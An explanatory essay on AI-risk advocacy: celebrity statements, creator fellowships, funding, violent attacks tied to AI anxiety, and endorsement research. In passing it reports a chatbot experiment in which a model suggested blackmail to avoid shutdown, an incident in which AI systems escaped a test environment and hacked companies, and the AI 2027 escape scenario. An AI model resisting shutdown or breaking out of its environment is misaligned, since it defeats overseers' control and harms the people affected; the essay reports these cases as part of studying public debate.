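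Restraint has drawbacks too. Leicht acknowledged one when he told Transformer that there is "a huge epistemic gap" between the people who think they are insiders and everyone else, and that he has no solution to it. His argument also depends on powerful people listening to experts, since expert credibility is less useful when governments ignore it. He wrote it when safety advocates had few recent policy wins.

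### Ideas that lose their conditions

A more general argument for restraint comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible, and that supplied much of AI safety's early money and staff. In *The fidelity model of spreading ideas* (2017), Kerry Vaughan explained why the Centre for Effective Altruism had become wary of the mass media. Vaughan starts with the children's game in which players whisper a message along a line and it comes out garbled. A written note would distort the message less and a forwarded email hardly at all, so the amount of distortion depends on the channel.

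Vaughan judges a channel by four features. Breadth is how many ideas it has room for, and depth is how much nuance each idea can keep. Environment is whether people in that setting are likely to change their minds, and feedback lets speakers notice a misunderstanding and adjust. A heated political argument on Twitter does badly on all four, while a long conversation in person does well.

The movement had learned this from "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary. Its advocates had developed the idea in a 15-page philosophy paper and a 100-page master's thesis, which considered, for example, whether somebody else would do equally good work in the job one turned down. Then they gave interviews, and one of the resulting headlines was "Join Wall Street. Save the world.", from which nobody could reconstruct the argument.

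A poor first version can also make later explanations less effective. Vaughan takes this point from a model by Owen Cotton-Barratt, which separates how much people know about an idea from how favourably they feel about it. Suppose that 30 people in a hundred would accept a careful explanation of AI risk. A headline wins over five of them and convinces another 15 of them that the subject is silly. The campaign gains five supporters, but the most it can ever win falls from 30 to 15. These numbers are invented, and the result assumes that none of the 15 ever reconsiders. Vaughan presents no data on how often people reconsider.

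A celebrity's signature is a poor channel by these tests. A thirty-word statement has little breadth or depth, and a signatory who has left the discussion can't correct a misunderstanding. According to Castanet, the note Prince Harry added to his signature on the 2025 statement ended "There is no second chance". Specialists would say this is true if an AI system is capable enough and has the wrong aims, but Harry left out those conditions.

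However, fame is not one of Vaughan's four features. The Centre for Effective Altruism moved towards books, podcasts and conferences, and an actor who spent two hours on a podcast with a specialist would probably do better by this standard than a professor with thirty seconds on the evening news. The model is an argument against short formats, and it counts against celebrities only because they mostly use such formats.

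*Why we're getting the fidelity model wrong*, a rough draft by a campaigner who has trained more than 500 activists, accepts the model but disagrees that it is a reason to stay off social media. People will hear about the idea there anyway, from somebody who half remembers it, so it would be better to publish the most faithful version the format allows. The campaigner compares this to meeting a stranger who has already heard about an "almost you" from a mutual acquaintance. This reply is especially strong for AI, which is in the news every day whether or not specialists take part. But the campaigner has more sympathy for Vaughan's doubts about the mass media, and researchers can measure how badly audiences garble a message.

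### Advertising, distraction and alarm

One complaint from people who doubt the danger itself is that the warnings are hype, because saying a product might end the world implies that it is very powerful. Emily Bender and Arvind Narayanan called the warnings hype in 2023. Castanet raised the question again when FLI published the 2025 statement, since AI companies sometimes exaggerate what their products can do, which makes the products easier to sell. Shortly before, an OpenAI researcher had claimed that ChatGPT had figured out unsolved mathematical problems. It had found existing solutions online, and mathematicians ridiculed the claim.

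Max Tegmark, FLI's president, answered that plenty of AI is overhyped and that investors should be careful, but that the technology had advanced faster over the previous four years than most people predicted. He is right that one silly claim about ChatGPT is little evidence of what later systems can do. But this doesn't quite answer the objection, because AI could be improving quickly while warnings about it also help to sell it.

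The signature lists are a better test of whether the warnings are advertisements. If they were, executives should be happy to sign all of them. Executives signed the one-sentence statement of May 2023 but mostly did not sign the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. The charge of hype is therefore plausible for the 2023 statement but much less so for the 2025 one, which called for a government ban on the product.

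Some celebrities have a commercial, or at least professional, interest in AI. The musician will.i.am, who signed the statement in 2025, has embraced AI in making music. The two positions are consistent, because the statement concerns superintelligence and doesn't oppose music tools. But his case shows why FLI might want to ask its famous signatories about their commercial interests in AI.

Another complaint is that talk of extinction distracts from problems that governments could fix now. Roger Cheng made it in *‘Will AI Kill Us All?’ Is the Wrong Question to Ask* (2026), which he wrote for the entertainment news site TheWrap in response to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Cheng called it laudable to raise the threat but thought the real need was for somebody to oversee the companies that build AI models. This is an odd objection to the campaigners, because they have asked for oversight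 since the pause letter of 2023.

A more serious version of the complaint is that attention is limited. A parliamentary committee that spends a month on superintelligence can't spend that month on biased hiring software. Experiments have found little sign that warnings about extinction make readers care less about present harms, but readers, unlike committees, don't have to divide a fixed schedule between the two.

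This complaint also conflicts with Leicht's. He fears that grievances about jobs and big companies will push extinction off the agenda, while the doubters fear the reverse. Both could be right only if they are talking about different audiences. Celebrities' public statements, such as Joseph Gordon-Levitt's complaints about chatbots and advertising, support Leicht's fear more than the doubters'.

Doubters also object that campaigners frighten people without evidence. Coxon wrote that people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His account of his colleagues' beliefs carries some weight because they work with the systems, although they could all be wrong. An actor's belief carries no such weight, but a long list of famous believers can still look like evidence to somebody skimming the news, and the organisers benefit from this whether or not they intend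 to. FLI can fairly reply that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell are on the same list and that the celebrities are relying on them, but then the audience should also hear that Yann LeCun disagrees with them.

### From *Superintelligence* to OpenAI

A person who takes in only part of the argument about AI may decide to build it before anyone else does. That is more dangerous than misunderstanding earning to give, which may lead someone to take an unsuitable bank job.

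Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. That August Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter and added that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In February 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and praised Bostrom's book. On 25 May he emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was almost definitely no. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. OpenAI was announced that December, with Musk and Altman as co-chairs.

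The email became public because Musk later sued OpenAI, accusing it of putting profit ahead of safety. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late.

Altman took from Bostrom only the idea that the technology was dangerous. He added the belief that nobody could stop it and a preference for somebody other than Google to build it. Bostrom had also warned that competing developers might cut corners on safety, which is an argument against starting another laboratory. The episode is therefore a problem for the fidelity model. A long, careful book conveys ideas about as faithfully as any medium can, and its clever readers took it seriously, but what followed was the kind of race that the specialists had hoped to avoid by keeping quiet.

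It's hard to say how much difference this made. Google had bought DeepMind in early 2014, so a rich company was already trying to build general AI before Bostrom's book came out. OpenAI might also have begun for other reasons, such as scientific ambition or money. The alarm probably helped to create one more competitor, which turned out to be important.

Of the harms that people blame on publicity, recruiting people to build AI is the only one that clearly involves a celebrity. Musk was famous for cars and rockets, but his fame mattered much less than his ability to pay for a laboratory. His alarm about AI had also led him to pay for safety research. Prince Harry's admirers could not start a rival to Google. The danger depends on who hears the warning, so a private dinner with a few investors might be riskier than a song that reaches millions of people.

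### John Sherman's two weeks at CAIS

In 2025, CAIS parted ways with John Sherman a little over two weeks after hiring him as director of public engagement. Clips had surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to walk to the laboratories and "burn them down". CAIS said the connotation of such statements did not reflect its values. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI development down once it learned what the companies were risking. Transformer, which reported all this, notes that he still describes AI in rather intense terms.

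Sherman was not a celebrity in the ordinary sense, but he had decades of experience in television. That makes the episode more worrying for anyone planning to use celebrities, who usually know less about the subject and have many more hours of old interviews for an opponent to search. An employer can also dismiss a director, whereas if FLI deleted an actor's name from a statement, he would keep talking and reporters would keep describing him as a signatory.

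On the other hand, CAIS acted quickly, and its reputation seems to have survived. It later backed Team Human and the songwriting contest, so its leaders evidently thought they could manage the risk.

### The attack on Sam Altman's house

Early on 10 April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. It set fire to an exterior gate, but security staff put out the fire and nobody was hurt. Less than an hour later police arrested a 20-year-old Texan outside OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away. Prosecutors allege that he threw the bottle and told the company's guards he wanted to burn down the building and kill everyone inside. They say he was carrying a document with the names and addresses of AI executives. Its author warned of humanity's "impending extinction" and wrote that anyone who urges others to kill must lead by example, according to Newsmax's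 *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026).

No court has yet tested most of this. The man pleaded not guilty in May to state charges that include attempted murder and carry between 19 years and life in prison (Associated Press, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty*, 2026). The two federal charges, possessing an unregistered firearm and damaging property with explosives, carry maximum sentences of 10 and 20 years respectively. His public defender, Diamond Ward, says prosecutors have inflated a vandalism case to win Altman's favour.

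Ward told reporters in July that her client had been suffering from acute psychosis and was now receiving treatment. The court heard that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, which offers treatment instead of ordinary prosecution, but the defence was not asking for it at that stage. A judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). In late October the Brazilian magazine Exame still reported only his not-guilty pleas to the state and federal charges.

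Police have also looked into whether he had help. Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, reported in June that they wanted to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout. The call alone is weak evidence that he had help.

The case alarms AI safety groups because the accused had spent time among them. He joined the online forum of the campaign group PauseAI about two years before the attack. PauseAI says he had no role in the group and none of his 34 messages explicitly called for violence, although it had flagged one as "ambiguous". Months before the attack, he told the producers of a podcast that he had considered "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of murdering a health insurance executive in 2024. In the recorded interview, he said he understood the frustration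 behind such ideas but violence was "not practical", according to Newsmax's *Altman Suspect Urged 'Luigi-ing' Tech CEOs* (2026). Anthony Aguirre, FLI's chief executive, condemned the attack the day it happened.

In a blog post, Altman suggested that a critical profile of him in The New Yorker that week might have played a part in the attack on his house. He also called fear and anxiety about AI "justified", as quoted in SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House* (2026).

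If the allegations are true, warnings of extinction probably had something to do with the attack, because the document repeats them. How much they contributed is unclear. Psychotic delusions can form around almost any frightening idea, and millions of people have heard the same warnings without becoming violent.

An attack four days earlier had a different motive. Somebody fired 13 shots at Ron Gibson's front door while he and his eight-year-old son were asleep, and left a note that said "NO DATA CENTERS". Gibson, a city councillor in Indianapolis, had supported a $500 million data centre in his district. Police had made no arrest by late October. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, counts both attacks as terrorism and sees potential for more, but has found no coordinated campaign, according to Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova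 fonte de terrorismo?* (2026). This danger would therefore remain even if a campaign talked only about local grievances, which is where Sherman and his allies want to start.

Defenders of mass campaigns point to the climate movement. Transformer argues that activists have warned for decades that climate change threatens humanity, yet oil executives have not faced the violence one would expect if such warnings reliably turned people into attackers. It also suggests that political organising gives angry people something better to do. The article offers no figures, but the first point seems roughly right and is good evidence that frightening messages do not usually lead to violence.

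The comparison with climate change has limits. Climate change happens over decades and billions of people contribute to it, while warnings about superintelligence often involve a handful of companies and a date within a few years, so a desperate listener could more easily imagine that stopping one person would help. The accused also had access to a peaceful campaign, and Ward says he had publicly supported peaceful measures. That outlet was not enough for him, although 34 messages in two years hardly amount to being organised.

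None of these reports connects either attack to a celebrity's warning. The man accused of attacking Altman's house had been reading and writing in forums used by specialists and committed activists. A celebrity campaign would reach far more people, a few of whom would be dangerously ill. Its message might also be calmer, since the 2025 statement calls for governments to impose a prohibition and does not mention everyone dying within ten years. Campaigners could reduce the risk further by keeping the conditions attached to their warnings and giving listeners something lawful to do.

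Fame may have mattered more as a possible reward for the attack. Afterward, strangers on Instagram and Reddit joked about it approvingly, some under their full names, and one asked where to contribute to a bail fund. Mangione had received the same treatment, including a musical and merchandise. An unhappy young man who wants an audience can see that an attack might make him famous, even if no celebrity has told him about AI risk.

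## The case for working through online creators

Advocates of working through online creators accept that a celebrity's signature conveys little of the argument about AI risk, and that specialists rarely interest anyone outside their field. So they look for people who are already good at holding an audience, give them time with researchers, and let them spend several months explaining what they have learned to followers who trust them.

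Jeffrey Ladish came to this view from research. He left the AI company Anthropic in 2022 and founded Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how AI systems can evade human control. A couple of years later he decided that the field had plenty of findings but too few people to explain them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. Strangers in bars and airports didn't understand terms such as "recursive self-improvement", but they were happy to talk once he told them "I think we might all die". That sentence leaves out every condition in the argument, but a stranger in a bar can ask what he means, and a creator's followers can do something similar in the comments.

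In its job advertisement *Head of Video*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) called public awareness "the single biggest bottleneck in AI safety". The claim is odd, given that the field doesn't yet know how to control a superintelligent system, but it explains why CAIS has put so much effort into video.

### Eight weeks at Frame

The Frame Fellowship, which Akshyae Singh co-founded, is the most conventional of the training programmes. Its first call for applicants, *The Frame Fellowship*, offered ten "storytellers" eight weeks in San Francisco with flights, housing, meals and a stipend. Manifund, a site where people raise money for such projects, presented the fellowship jointly with two other organisations, Mox and Explainable. Mox had earlier planned a three-month version for twenty people, arguing that video buys a lot of viewing time per dollar.

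Frame chose 11 fellows from more than 150 applicants, and they worked there from January to March 2026. They had studio space, sessions with established AI safety YouTubers such as Rob Miles, and introductions to researchers. In return, 60% of what they published during the eight weeks had to be about AI's effects on society. The requirement is loose, because a video about losing a job to a chatbot counts as much as one about extinction. Janet Oganah, a Kenyan-born fellow whose TikTok audience is about 70% women, mostly posts about AI and work.

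*The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, written by one of the founders, reports that the fellows produced more than 260 pieces of content, which drew an estimated 7 million views. Each fellow averaged about three pieces a week, and each piece averaged about 27,000 views, although a few hits probably account for much of the total. "Many" fellows increased their audiences between two and twelve times. At least one of them has only about 6,000 followers, and an account of that size can double with one lucky video, so this growth may be less impressive than it sounds. Frame had also picked the most promising applicants, whose audiences might have grown anyway.

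The founder counts views, followers and contracts, but reports no check of the videos' accuracy. The case for creators needs evidence of accuracy more than evidence of reach, because popular people can clearly get views.

Drew Spartz, whose YouTube channel Species has more than 300,000 subscribers, gave the fellows advice that also shows what can go wrong. He had made a video about an experiment in which one of Anthropic's chatbots suggested it could resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. Few people watched it. He then found a detail deep in the company's research paper that let him replace "blackmail" in the title with "murder", and the video reached 10 million views. He didn't invent the detail, but he had learned the subject well enough to find the most frightening thing in it, and he got more views by putting that first. Spartz has since turned to stories about how AI might take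 over the world, because stories evoke "the most primal caveman emotion".

Frame changed its approach for a second group of fellows, extending the programme from eight weeks to ten after the first fellows complained that it was too short. The new programme is scheduled for 7 September to 15 November 2026. *Meet the Fellows* introduces the 14 participants, who include a former CNBC correspondent, a video journalist who has worked for the BBC and CNN, a professor who teaches AI ethics and a man with a doctorate in AI. People with these backgrounds should make fewer mistakes than a newcomer from BookTok, the part of TikTok devoted to novels, where one of the first fellows came from.

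Frame also planned to place several of the 14 fellows inside AI safety organisations, including CAIS and Apart Research, whose hackathons one fellow would publicise. Working beside researchers probably helps with accuracy too. But Frame described the job to those organisations as to "amplify your messages", which is a publicist's work, and part of the reason for using creators was that their followers regard them as independent.

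### A month of daily videos

In July 2026 nearly 60 people moved into Lighthaven, a converted hotel in Berkeley that the rationalist community uses as a conference centre, for a camp called Plz Don't Kill Us. Aella ran it with Ronny Fernandez, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) paid part of the cost. Fellows lived there free for the month, but each had to post a video of at least 15 seconds by 11:59 pm every day or leave. Transformer reported that the videos could be about anything that wasn't "neglectfully misinformed" or needlessly cruel. Specialists and internet celebrities visited, and the musician Grimes joined by video call.

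The organisers worked hard to convince the fellows that they didn't have to mention AI. Fernandez thought that anyone running such a programme would accidentally create "an indoctrination camp" unless they tried very hard not to. He and his colleagues wanted each fellow to build a following around whatever they cared about. If some of them later decided that AI was worth a video, their followers would have reason to believe they meant it. The organisers also hoped to know a few future stars. "If we ever need to call on them, then we can," said keltan, an organiser who works for MIRI. That hope fits awkwardly with letting creators choose their own subjects, although nobody at the camp had promised to help.

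Most of the fellows never had a viral video, and the camp's most-watched video was a joke about a woman who had texted her ex-boyfriend. Avalon Warren, who has over 1.3 million followers on Instagram and TikTok, came closest to what the organisers wanted. She had mostly posted about hair, makeup and fashion, but after the camp began she made a video about the July incident in which OpenAI's systems broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

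Avisha NessAiver had a bigger success with a TikTok correcting false claims about data centres' water use. It got more than 6 million views and 800,000 likes, and he added nuance in a second video. A long, influential essay by Andy Masley on the same subject had 452 likes on Substack. Likes are much easier to get on TikTok, so the comparison overstates NessAiver's success, and he was already skilled enough to pass for one of the camp's mentors. But the video is still a good example of a creator reaching a large audience while staying accurate. He was also defending AI companies against a false accusation while living with people who think those companies might kill everyone, which suggests that the fellows' freedom was real.

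The fellows varied less in their views on extinction. Fernandez said he would encourage anyone who wanted to argue against taking the risk seriously, but Transformer's reporter watched hundreds of the camp's videos and never saw one that made that argument. People who doubt the danger may not apply to a camp called Plz Don't Kill Us. Fernandez also admitted that fellows who thought he or Aella was cool would have some incentive to agree with them. Either way, people who followed several fellows would not have learned from their videos that experts disagree.

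CJ the X, a video essayist who advised the camp and MIRI, thought the organisers still wanted too much control over the message. CJ told them, "You need to be losing control of the narrative," but doubted that they were "willing to let go of being right". CJ also suspected that the camp could reach only people who already agreed with its founders unless it made a moral argument, such as one about billionaires for the left or family values for the right.

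The advice is probably sound for anyone who wants a popular movement. It is much harder to accept for people who chose to work through creators because they wanted the argument conveyed accurately. If a creator blames greed, viewers will understand the video but come away with a theory of AI risk that most specialists would reject.

### Alterman's objection

Tyler Alterman, a fellow at Plz Don't Kill Us, worked professionally in effective altruism during the 2010s. Transformer's reporter asked him what would happen if someone like the singer Ariana Grande, who has 363 million Instagram followers and no connection to AI safety, joined the camp. "It'd be jarring, it would alienate a bunch of her fans," he said, adding that she would be "taking away the thing that we're fighting for", by which he meant something like human excellence and creative expression. In his experience, effective altruists,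 including his younger self, put people off by becoming "a cause zombie".

Alterman predicted that fans who came for songs would resent a campaign. He also thought that a singer who gave up singing for advocacy would lose something valuable even if every fan stayed. He had no figures to support his prediction about fans, and it seems too strong for a star who posts about AI once or twice, since plenty of singers have supported causes without losing their careers. The prediction is more plausible for a star who takes up the subject permanently, as the case for working through creators requires.

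The objection therefore counts more against Frame's 60% rule than against a signature. If a woman who reviews romance novels suddenly devotes 60% of her videos to AI, her followers may reasonably feel they subscribed to something else. The organisers of Plz Don't Kill Us avoided this problem by not requiring any content about AI, but their feed filled up with jokes about ex-boyfriends.

### What Team Human's 300 million counts

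Team Human, a campaign that more than 60 creators launched in October 2026, asks less of them than either programme does. They sign a statement, and some explain why they signed. Mario Joos, Oliver Gilpin and Spartz founded the campaign, according to Diario TI (2026), a Spanish-language technology site. In Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, the signers "call for a global slowdown through international agreements". The campaign wants governments to track the specialised chips that AI needs, restrict how and when companies build new systems, and set up a watchdog modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries comply with nuclear agreements.

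The campaign's total of more than 300 million adds up each channel's subscribers, so a teenager who follows the engineer Mark Rober, the animated science channel Kurzgesagt and the gamer Preston is counted three times. Rober alone has 83.1 million subscribers, more than a quarter of the total. The top 21 channels on Team Human's list have about 276 million between them, so most of the creators add very little to the total.

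The total is also not a count of supporters. As Diario TI points out, a subscriber has not signed the petition and doesn't automatically share a creator's opinion of it. Someone may have subscribed to Rober years ago for his engineering stunts and not watched him since. Several of the channels make gaming or family videos, and presumably many of their viewers are too young to vote. A better measure of support would be the number of ordinary people who sign, whose names CAIS has promised to deliver to lawmakers.

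The creators also signed for different reasons. Joseph's Machines, a channel about elaborate contraptions, cited the July incident, in which hundreds of AI models escaped a test environment and hacked a real company. Lindsay Nikole said she signed to protect the environment and was also worried about critical thinking and creativity. Jenny Hoyos wanted to fight AI-generated misinformation.

A global slowdown suits the first reason best, because it would give engineers more time to learn how to contain systems that break out of their tests. It might also help the environment if it led companies to build fewer data centres. It would do little about misinformation, because people can already produce as much as they like with existing models. Rules about labelling would serve Hoyos better. Still, when she gives her own reason, viewers learn why she signed, which they wouldn't learn from a shared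 script.

Team Human is less careful about the people it claims as allies. It describes the Statement on Superintelligence as a call to build no "smarter-than-human AI" until scientists and the public agree, but the statement concerns only systems that far outperform people at nearly everything. The campaign also mentions Pacing the Frontier, an appeal by more than 1,300 employees of AI companies. The appeal asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI down, and Diario TI warns against treating it as support for the same ban. The campaigners, not the celebrities, wrote the campaign's page, and its readers could easily miss the difference.

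### Longer videos

Hank Green, an author and science educator, is the best-known creator to have spent real time on the subject. One of his channels, SciShow, ran an episode sponsored by ControlAI, a British campaign group. ControlAI's own YouTube channel received just over 8,000 views for all of its videos in 2025 and early 2026. The SciShow episode got 1.8 million views and another paid collaboration got 1.6 million, so ControlAI had good reason to pay to reach other people's audiences.

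In a written statement quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, Green himself leaned towards "it's silly to think AI would kill us", but added that he was a very optimistic person and that the technology was very weird. On his personal channel he has interviewed Senator Bernie Sanders, critics of AI hype and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. None of those interviews was sponsored. His coverage is close to what an honest account of the subject requires, because it includes the experts' disagreement as well as the warning.

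The blogger at fromjason.xyz complained that Green had promoted the book in an hour-long video and then made another whose argument sounded like what AI executives tell Congress. The blogger sees talk of extinction as a way for large companies to win rules that would eliminate openly available models. Calling Green a mouthpiece for the industry is unfair to someone who also interviews its critics. But each interview is a separate video, so a viewer who watches only one gets only one side. Even if a creator covers the subject fairly over several months, viewers have to keep watching for that long to see both sides.

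The channel AI in Context puts as much work as it can into each video. The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours started it in 2025, with the former actor Aric Floyd as presenter. Its first long video was about *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might escape human control within a few years, and its second was about Elon Musk's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". The videos took 9 and 11 weeks to make and cost about $160,000 and $174,000, including staff time. Writing the script took the most time. The team showed drafts to colleagues and outside volunteers, and had technical advisers approve the result before release.

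The team expected the first video to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views, but by December 2025 it had 8.9 million. Frame's first fellows got fewer views from all 260 of their pieces combined, although they had only eight weeks and made much shorter videos. The second video had 2.7 million views. Green liked it so much that he told his followers to watch it twice so that YouTube would recommend it to other people. The team saw no noticeable effect on views, though it may have gained some subscribers. One case proves little, but it is a reason not to count on a star's recommendation to bring in most of the viewers.

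Even when a long video includes careful qualifications, many viewers may leave before hearing them. The average view covered 29% of the first video and 35% of the second, a little over nine minutes in each case. Some people watched to the end and many must have left almost at once, so a qualification near the end reached far fewer people than the opening did.

One critic thought that the *AI 2027* video left out the most important qualifications. He argued that viewers should have been told that the scenario rests largely on its authors' intuitions, and that other researchers think the forecasting model's structure produces early dates whatever data goes into it. He also objected that the video made the authors' assumptions sound like the general opinion of experts. If he is right, several weeks of scriptwriting and a review by advisers did not prevent these problems, perhaps because the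 advisers already found the scenario believable. The comments on the video were friendlier, and 97.3% of the people who rated it liked it, but they were judging its quality as a video, and few of them could have known what was missing.

### Who pays

Most of the money for this work comes from groups that want the public to worry about AI. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had funded 30 creators' projects by April 2026 and planned to spend $100,000 a month. According to its *Digital Media Accelerator*, FLI looks for people who can explain "control problems" and "misaligned goals" to audiences that have never heard of them. Team Human says it paid nobody to sign, but acknowledges that CAIS separately sponsors videos about AI safety, which creators must label as sponsored. A creator can therefore sign without pay and still be paid for a video by CAIS, the campaign's main backer. Opponents will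 mention this, although it doesn't make the signature insincere.

When the camp Plz Don't Kill Us invited applications, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called the movement's inner circle "a Berkeley lifestyle grift fueled by unaccountable dark money". His own firm had just finished an eight-week course for online creators. Transformer asked the camp's fellows about the charge that they were manufacturing a grassroots movement. One said, "That does fit the technical definition. Like, sure," and most seemed unconcerned.

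The industry's side has far more money for politics. AI developers and investors have given over $180 million to political funds and groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Some of that came from Anthropic, which has backed a group that favours regulation, so the total doesn't measure opposition to AI safety. Most of the money is also unrelated to creators.

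Part of the money went on creating the appearance of popular support. Build American AI, funded by the pro-industry network Leading the Future, boasted of more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* revealed that the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000, about a dollar a name, on advertisements asking people to help America "beat China" by handing over their contact details. A politician can learn very little from that supporter count, or from Team Human's 300 million, about how many people would vote on the issue.

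The payments to influencers are harder to trace. In Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, Philip Dowdell identified more than 80 people on X who had probably been paid to promote articles that mostly favoured the AI industry. Their links passed through a tracking address that he connected to Urban Legend, a marketing company that pays creators for each click or sign-up. He counted at least two dozen campaigns about AI, including some that defended selling Nvidia's chips to China and others that attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke". Only three of the promoted articles were cautious about AI. Most of the posts had no sign that they were paid for, although one said it was an advertisement and named Build American AI.

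The Midas Project, a group that campaigns to hold AI companies to account, publishes Model Republic and was due to host one of Frame's second group of fellows, so it is not neutral. But other people can follow the same links, and the evidence for Urban Legend's involvement looks strong. The evidence about who hired the company is much weaker. Radauskas (2026) treats the payments as alleged in *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics*, and nobody has conclusively tied Nvidia to them.

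American disclosure rules leave a large gap for paid posts about AI policy. The Federal Trade Commission expects people who are paid to endorse a product to say so clearly, but an opinion on chip exports or a pause in AI development isn't obviously a product. Federal election rules require campaigns to report their spending but don't require paid influencers to mention it in their posts, and a post about AI policy may not name a candidate at all. YouTube has its own rule requiring creators to flag paid promotions. Many creators seem willing to hide payments when they can. In NewsGuard's *Pay to Say* (2026), an undercover test, 35% of TikTok influencers agreed to promote midterm candidates without disclosing the payment.

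It is unclear whether sponsorship weakens trust in a warning about AI. In experiments with ordinary advertising, people have tended to believe a message somewhat less once they notice that somebody paid for it, although many never notice the sponsorship label. Viewers may be more forgiving when a nonprofit pays a science channel to discuss a public danger, or less forgiving if they see the creator as a friend whose opinion someone has bought. Sponsorship didn't keep people from watching ControlAI's SciShow episode, which has 1.8 million views, but the view count doesn't measure whether they believed it.

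Labels also don't cover the kind of support that Frame provides. After its first programme, 60% of the fellows received funding, contracts or partnerships from FLI, ControlAI and similar groups. A label on a sponsored video applies only to that video, so viewers don't learn from it that a creator spent the winter in housing provided by people who want her to talk about AI, or that she hopes for another grant in the spring.

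## Whether famous messengers change beliefs and behaviour

Famous people could affect what the public thinks about AI risk through their credibility, through the audience's attachment to them, or simply by attracting attention. Psychologists usually divide a speaker's credibility into expertise (how much they seem to know) and trustworthiness (how honest they seem). Geoffrey Hinton has a lot of expertise in AI and Prince Harry has none, but a listener might still trust the prince because he has nothing to sell. If famous people persuade mainly through credibility, a scientist should usually be more persuasive than a singer.

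Parasocial attachment is the familiarity people develop with a performer who doesn't know they exist. Someone who has watched Hank Green for ten years may take his worries roughly as seriously as a friend's. Such attachment should sway fans and hardly anyone else, and it should make a creator who talks to the camera every week more persuasive than an actor who plays other people.

A celebrity can draw attention to an idea without persuading anyone of it. A reader might open an article about superintelligence because Prince Harry is in the headline, then make up her mind based on what Hinton says in the fourth paragraph. Prince Harry's involvement is useful in this case even if she thinks his opinion is worthless.

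A celebrity can also distract from the message. *How endorser attributes influence conservation communication*, a paper on environmental campaigns, describes an eye-tracking experiment in which people looked at advertisements for longer if a celebrity appeared in them. But in another experiment it cites, audiences remembered a conservation message less well when it came from a celebrity than when it came from an unknown person. Perhaps people were looking at the celebrity instead of reading.

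### Immunisation tweets in Indonesia

The best evidence on celebrity campaigns comes from a randomised experiment that Alatas, Chandrasekhar and colleagues (2023) describe in *Do Celebrity Endorsements Matter?* They recruited 37 Indonesian celebrities, including musicians, actors and television personalities, and nine organisations, with over 11 million Twitter followers in total. In 2015 and 2016 an app used these accounts to post immunisation messages chosen at random from 550 that the health ministry had approved. Celebrities could veto a message but not edit it, and none used the veto.

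The researchers also signed up 1,032 ordinary users, mostly students. The app posted some messages from a celebrity's account and others from a student's account, which the celebrity then retweeted. This let the researchers separate a celebrity's influence from the size of her audience, because Twitter showed readers only who had written a message and who had most recently retweeted it.

Suppose Citra follows Budi, who follows a pop star. If the star posts a message and Budi retweets it, Citra sees the star's name. If a student posts it, the star retweets it and then Budi does, Citra sees only the student's name and Budi's. Readers in Citra's position were the same distance from the star in both cases, but only in the first did they know the star was involved. Messages with the star's name visible got 72% more likes and retweets than those without it.

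One difficulty is that people like Budi choose what to pass on, and the star's name could affect who does. To check this, the researchers had the app retweet messages from the accounts of randomly chosen participants. The estimated effect was at least as large, but the sample was much smaller and the result could be due to chance (*p* = 0.119).

A celebrity's direct followers saw her name either way, but they liked or retweeted a message about three times as often when she seemed to have written it herself. Alatas and colleagues attribute about two-thirds of the total celebrity effect to apparent authorship. That share is approximate because it combines estimates from direct followers with estimates from people one step further away.

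This is bad news for open letters, because signing a text that somebody else wrote is more like retweeting it than posting a message in one's own voice. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was probably wise to publish its signatories' personal comments with the statement, even though several of the comments changed its meaning. But the Indonesian celebrities didn't write their "own" messages either. Followers responded to a familiar name above words that the ministry had checked. A campaign could therefore get both the authorship effect and an accurate text, if nobody objects to presenting the text as the celebrity's own.

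Some of the experiment's messages, chosen at random, also named a medical source such as the health ministry, and followers retweeted these 27% less often (*p* = 0.048). Alatas and colleagues suggest that people share information partly to show that they can tell what is worth knowing, which is less impressive if the ministry's name is already attached. Or a sourced claim may just seem like old news. This doesn't show that viewers would share a video about AI less if it mentioned Yann LeCun's objections, because naming a source is different from adding a qualification. But campaigners can't assume that the most careful version of a message will be shared the most.

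Retweeting takes almost no effort, so the researchers also telephoned 2,441 people who followed at least one participating celebrity. They had randomly assigned half of the celebrities to start before the survey and the rest afterwards, so some respondents had by chance seen more of the campaign than others. Seeing about 15 more messages over roughly a month raised the share who had heard of the campaign's hashtag from just under 8% to a little over 9%.

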